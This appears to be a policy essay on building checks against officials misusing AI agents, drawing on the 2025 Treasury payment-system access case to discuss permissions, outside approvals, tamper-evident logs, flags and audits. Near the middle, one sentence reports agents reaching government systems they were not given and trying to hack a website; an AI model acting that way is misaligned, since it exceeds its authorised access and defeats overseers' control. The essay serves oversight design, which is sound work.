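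A check against the agency head's list would therefore stop a 301st dismissal but approve these 300.

The agency head can widen A with a new instruction and widen T by having an administrator change the account's settings, but neither step changes L. A law-following agent would check the order against L, but the agency head may be able to replace that agent with a more obedient one. Any other check on L has to be outside the agency head's control.

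### From the request to the record

Federal agencies use two standard forms for personnel actions. A manager requests an action by filling out an SF-52, the *Request for Personnel Action*. It names the employee and the proposed date, and has space for the signatures of the people who request and authorise the action. After approving the request, the personnel office issues an SF-50, the *Notification of Personnel Action*, which records the action, its date and the legal authority for it.

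An agent that fills in SF-52s to dismiss 300 people has only drafted the dismissals. If it also approves the forms and enters the results in the personnel database, it has executed the dismissals, and other systems will treat all 300 people as former employees.

The stage between the two forms is a good place for a fixed check because the law already specifies much of what must happen then. Before dismissing a protected employee for misconduct, an agency generally has to give 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, allow at least seven days for a reply, and issue a written decision. Software could block the SF-50 unless the file contained a notice at least 30 days old, the employee's reply or proof that the reply period had ended, and a decision signed by someone other than the requester.

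If the agency head gave the order this morning, that rule would stop all 300 dismissals. But the agent could also draft the notices and decisions, and a month later all 300 files would be complete and the dismissals would pass the rule, even though the stated reasons were false. Someone who read the documents together might notice 300 people accused of the same misconduct in nearly the same words, which is a reason to check the documents as well.

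The agency head could also avoid the rule by changing the data it relies on. Probationary employees have much weaker protection, so someone with write access could mark long-serving employees as probationary and then dismiss them. The check would need to take each person's length of service from a record that the agency couldn't edit. Even then, the agency head could order an administrator to turn the rule off.

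### The Treasury account that could write

A case involving a human employee at the US Treasury in early 2025 shows how an account's actual permissions can differ from what officials say they are. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes most of the federal government's payments. It paid out more than $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). Other agencies use the bureau's Secure Payment System to create and certify their payments.

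In January 2025 the Treasury set up a two-person team to work with DOGE. Tom Krause led it, and Marko Elez, a software engineer, did the technical work. According to the *Krause declaration* (Krause, 2025), DOGE had recommended Elez, who had worked at several of Elon Musk's companies. The two were to study how payments moved through the bureau and help identify foreign aid payments for review.

The bureau planned to let Elez view data but not change it. *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025), by one of the bureau's deputy commissioners, describes the precautions. Elez had to use a bureau laptop that logged his activity and blocked USB drives, and he was supposed to read the databases only at quiet times. Krause had no account on the payment systems and could only watch while someone else used them.

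According to Roll Call's *Administration agrees to restrict DOGE access to Treasury payment system*, a Justice Department lawyer told a federal judge on February 5 that both men had read-only access. On February 11, Gioeli swore that Elez's account on the Secure Payment System database had mistakenly been given read/write permission. Elez had resigned on February 6 after reporters linked him to racist posts on social media.

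The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives different dates in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). Nathan Tankus, a journalist who had followed the case closely and is quoted in Techdirt's *A Dangerous Lack Of Clarity*, also gives different dates.

| Account of events | Write permission began | Write permission ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gioeli, sworn on February 11, 2025 | By February 5 | February 6 |
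| GAO, from the account's logs | January 31 | February 1 |
| Tankus, on the access request | February 1 | February 5 |

The Treasury Office of Inspector General gives the same dates as GAO. The logs are probably the best evidence, since Gioeli's staff were still investigating when he made his statement. Tankus describes the written request, and staff may have updated that request and the account itself on different days.

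If GAO's dates are right, the permission was already read-only when Elez first logged in on February 5, so he never had a chance to use the write permission. If Gioeli's are right, Elez was logged in with write permission that day, under the supervision of bureau staff, and the government's lawyer incorrectly told the judge that Elez's access was read-only.

According to all three official accounts, Elez is not known to have changed anything. Gioeli said that, to the best of the bureau's knowledge, Elez never knew he had the permission. GAO found no evidence of changes to the data, but it calls its findings on access preliminary and had received no reply from Elez.

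Elez's access to information still caused a problem. On January 30 he emailed two DOGE staff at another agency a spreadsheet of foreign aid payments containing the names of more than 350 people. He had protected the file with a password but put the password in the same email. The bureau's software was not set up to catch such emails to other federal agencies, and staff found this one only when they examined his laptop after he had left.

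### How the mistake happened

The Treasury Office of Inspector General attributes the write permission to human error and doesn't count it as an audit finding, because staff corrected it within a day and Elez didn't use it. GAO reports that the access request had gone back and forth between "read-only" and "read/write", and that the last version before approval specified "read/write". An administrator then set up the account that way.

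The administrator had therefore followed the last written request, even though it contradicted the bureau's plan. GAO found that the bureau had no process for checking that an employee's access matched what the authorising official had approved. It recommended creating one, and the bureau agreed. The check would need a single clear statement of the approved access, because comparing the account with the last entry in the request would have shown no error.

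Another precaution failed because officials assumed that someone else had checked. Elez was supposed to sign the bureau's security rules before getting access. Officials believed he had signed them because he had a bureau laptop, which employees normally can't get without signing. An AI agent could likewise gain further access unchecked if each team took the agent's existing access as proof that another team had approved it.

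In *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026), Democratic senators Warren and Wyden asked the Treasury secretary whether the department would have found write permission acceptable if the person requesting access had meant to ask for it. Comparing the permission with the plan can catch mistakes, but it can't stop officials who deliberately change the plan.

### Read-only access to data or to code

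Officials and their critics also disagreed about what "read-only" covered. A payment system contains data about who should be paid and code that processes the payments. A change to the code could affect every payment it processes without anyone editing a record by hand, while a change to one payment record may misdirect one payment.

On February 5 the government agreed to a court order limiting who could access the bureau's "payment records" and "payment system of records". The order allowed Krause and Elez "read only" access to payment records. Techdirt objected that the order didn't define these terms and might not cover the code at all. On that reading, DOGE staff could still change the software and run it. Techdirt also cited earlier reports that Elez seemed to have administrator privileges and might have changed the live system.

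Part of the confusion came from the order's use of "system of records," which resembles the engineers' term "system of record" but means something else. The Privacy Act of 1974 defines a system of records as a collection of information about individuals that an agency can search by name or another identifier. An order written in the language of privacy law may therefore contain little about software.

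The later evidence mostly supports the officials' account of the code. According to Gioeli, the bureau gave Elez copies of the source code for three payment systems on January 28. He could edit these copies in a separate environment but couldn't transfer his edits to the live systems. GAO also lists access to a copy of the code, and says the team made no changes to the systems during the period GAO examined.

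Elez could therefore draft code but not execute it on the payment systems. His draft would have taken effect only if someone with permission to update the live software had installed it. To limit an AI agent in the same way, an office would have to specify separately whether the agent can change data, live code and account permissions, because "read-only" alone doesn't make clear which of these it covers.

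### People who can give orders don't need write access

A senior official with no write access can tell someone who has it what to do. Ten former Treasury officials made this point to the court in Leibenluft, Sarin, Gregg and colleagues (2025), *Brief of Amici Curiae Former Treasury Department Officials*. They cited a *New York Times* report that Krause had pressed career staff to hold back payments that another agency had certified. The career official then in charge had told Krause he didn't believe the Treasury had the legal authority to stop the payments. The Treasury secretary later gave Krause that official's duties.

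The brief also quotes a sworn statement from another bureau official that Krause worked to carry out a decision to pause certain foreign aid payments. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Treasury Update* argues that the government's filings describe a new way for DOGE staff and civil servants to work together to reject payments. If so, the absence of changes made from Elez's account shows only that he didn't edit the database himself, not who decided which payments went ahead.

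Whether those pauses were lawful is a separate question. The administration linked its review to the president's order on foreign aid. Under federal law, a certifying officer at the agency is responsible for the legality of a payment, and a disbursing official at the Treasury sends the money. Leibenluft and colleagues argue that the bureau has to pay what an agency has properly certified, apart from checking the arithmetic and collecting certain debts.

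This is a strong form of separation of duties, because the two officials work for different agencies. But it protects much better against wrongful payments than against wrongful withholding. Both officials must act to make a payment, so either one can stop it. A leader who wants to punish a state or charity by cutting off its money therefore needs only one cooperative official.

The 300 dismissals are different because the harmful act itself would need two approvals. An office designing a two-person rule therefore has to know which outcome it wants to prevent. For legally required payments, a second approval to *withhold* the money might be more useful than one to release it.

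### Changing permissions is a chokepoint task

Krause could give orders but couldn't change the payment system himself. He needed someone with write access, or an administrator who would give it to someone else. Granting write access is a chokepoint task when the person seeking power neither has it nor controls someone who does, because few people can grant it and it makes many later actions possible.

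Permission changes are also much easier to check than the actions they allow. The Treasury Office of Inspector General examined how the bureau had granted and removed access for 20 users over five months. The bureau makes nearly 1.3 billion payments a year. Nobody could review each of those, but one person could review every permission change, even if there were hundreds a year. The reviewer would also have less to interpret, because the record only needs to show whose account changed, the old and new access levels, how long the change lasts and who approved it.

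The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the bureau had no written procedure for modifying access to the database behind the Payment Automation Manager, which handles about 88% of federal payments. An official said staff generally understood how to do it. The bureau says it has since moved that database and adopted a written procedure for all its databases.

When a procedure is unwritten, an administrator has no rule to point to, which makes it hard to refuse an improper request. It is also hard to hand the job safely to an AI agent, which might complete in seconds a change that a human administrator would have questioned. No agent should be able to raise its own permissions, and a person should approve any change that gives another agent write access to a system of record. Agents can safely have more freedom to *remove* permissions, because a delay would leave a mistaken permission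 in place, although removal can also lock out someone trying to stop an abuse.

Replacing an administrator can have the same effect as changing a permission. If an administrator refuses to give the personnel agent write access, the agency head can appoint someone who will. The database may record this only as an ordinary staff change. Permission checks should therefore cover both what privileged accounts can do and sudden changes in who holds them.

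All of this assumes that agents stay within the access people give them, but DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that agents have also reached government systems they weren't given access to.

### Approval from a second institution

A second approver can stop the agency head only if they work for someone else. The agency's software could prepare the SF-50s for the 300 dismissals, but the dismissals could take effect only after an outside institution had approved them with a digital signature. The institution would keep the secret signing key on its own computers, so an agency administrator could remove the signature check from the agency's software but couldn't forge an approval.

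Other systems would also have to require the signature. Otherwise, an agency head could bypass the requirement by removing the check from the agency's own database. Payroll is one possible place to require it, because many federal agencies already use a payroll provider in another department. If the provider kept paying employees until it received a signed approval, the agency head couldn't cut off their pay just by altering the agency's database, though the agency could still lock them out of the building.

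Requiring a second approval for every personnel action would be slow and would probably turn that approval into a formality. It makes more sense for unusual changes, such as exceeding a set number of dismissals in a month or granting write access to the personnel database. The dismissal limit should apply to the running total, like a cap on voter removals.

A second agency in the executive branch can stop an agency head but is a weaker check on a president, who may be able to give orders to both agencies. A court is more independent, but its review can be narrow, as it was in the Treasury litigation. Nineteen states sued over the DOGE team's access, and court orders barred the team from the payment systems from February 8. In Vargas (2025), *Opinion and Order*, the judge recalls finding that the Treasury had probably acted unlawfully by rushing the process and giving too little thought to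 privacy and security.

On April 11 Vargas allowed a new team member, Ryan Wunderly, access if he completed practical training and filed a financial disclosure report. The Treasury had provided twelve sworn statements on matters such as training, vetting and supervision. She declined to examine its daily operations more closely, because a court reviewing this kind of claim decides whether the agency's decision was reasonable, not whether the judge would have made the same one. She did not consider whether the Treasury could lawfully stop particular payments, because the states had said they weren't challenging that.

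The case therefore improved how the Treasury gave people access, but it did not settle what officials could order those people to do. An agency head with well-trained, properly vetted staff might pass the same kind of review and still give them an unlawful order. To stop the 300 dismissals, the outside approver would have to examine the reasons for them as well as the procedure. The government appealed in July 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems*.

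### Logs that the agency can't rewrite

Forethought proposes that governments keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and designate them as federal records. Officials would then have a legal duty to preserve the logs, but this wouldn't physically prevent an administrator from deleting them. An agency also can't rely on the company that supplied the model to have a copy, because government contracts often forbid the company to retain any data, according to Forethought.

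A second institution could hold a copy of each entry as the agent creates it. If the contents are too sensitive to share, it could hold a short code that shows whether anyone has altered them. For log entry e₁, e₂ and so on, the software calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same code. Each new code depends on the one before it. If the agency sends the latest code to a court or to Congress every day, it can't later change an old entry without producing codes that no longer match. The outside institution doesn't need to see the log until it has a reason to investigate.

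This method reveals changes to existing log entries. It doesn't show whether the entries were originally true, or whether someone gave the agent's operator an instruction by phone.

The Treasury case shows both the value of logs and this limit. GAO used account logs to determine when Elez had write permission, and those dates contradict a sworn statement. But bureau officials couldn't give GAO a full list of the systems Krause had seen, because watching someone else's screen left no log entries linked to him. An agent could leave a better record than a human assistant if its log included the official's instruction as well as the resulting tool calls. An investigator looking into the dismissals could then see who had supplied the 300 names and what reason they had given.

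### Automatic flags and wider audits

A log can help prevent damage only if someone reads it in time. Forethought suggests that software should automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the US court that reviews secret surveillance requests. If the oversight body controlled that software, the agency head couldn't block the warnings on their own.

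The flags would be most useful for events that need little interpretation. Software can detect that an account has gained write access, that logging has stopped or that an agent is about to dismiss 300 people. It is much worse at detecting when a reorganisation is a purge. If it flagged every unusual personnel decision, a committee with a small staff would soon have more warnings than it could read.

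A flag also doesn't stop the action it describes. Congressional committees can demand documents and question officials, but they can't usually reverse a dismissal, and a committee led by the agency head's allies may do nothing. Ordinary federal courts generally don't act until someone with a legal claim sues. The flag should therefore come with a delay long enough for the recipient to respond and for the employees to learn of the order and challenge it. The agency head shouldn't be able to shorten the delay alone, although a second institution might be justified in shortening it in a real emergency.

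Audits are slower but can be more thorough. Forethought wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security agencies, where secrecy makes other oversight difficult. An agency head can't fire GAO's auditors, because they work for Congress. But Warren and Wyden asked for the Treasury review on February 4, 2025, and GAO published its report almost 15 months later, after both members of the original team had left. GAO also can't force agencies to follow its recommendations. The bureau agreed with three of the six and took no clear position on the others.

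An audit like that might not save the 300 employees' jobs, but it could help the employees win those jobs back and make the next attempt harder. If auditors regularly test agents with invented orders instead of waiting for a complaint, they could also find weak permissions before anyone abuses them.

Forethought also calls for stronger protection for national security whistleblowers, especially those who want to speak to Congress. The same protection would help an administrator whose agency head orders them to turn off a check. Software can flag when the check stops, but the administrator may know about the order beforehand and can explain why the agency head gave it.
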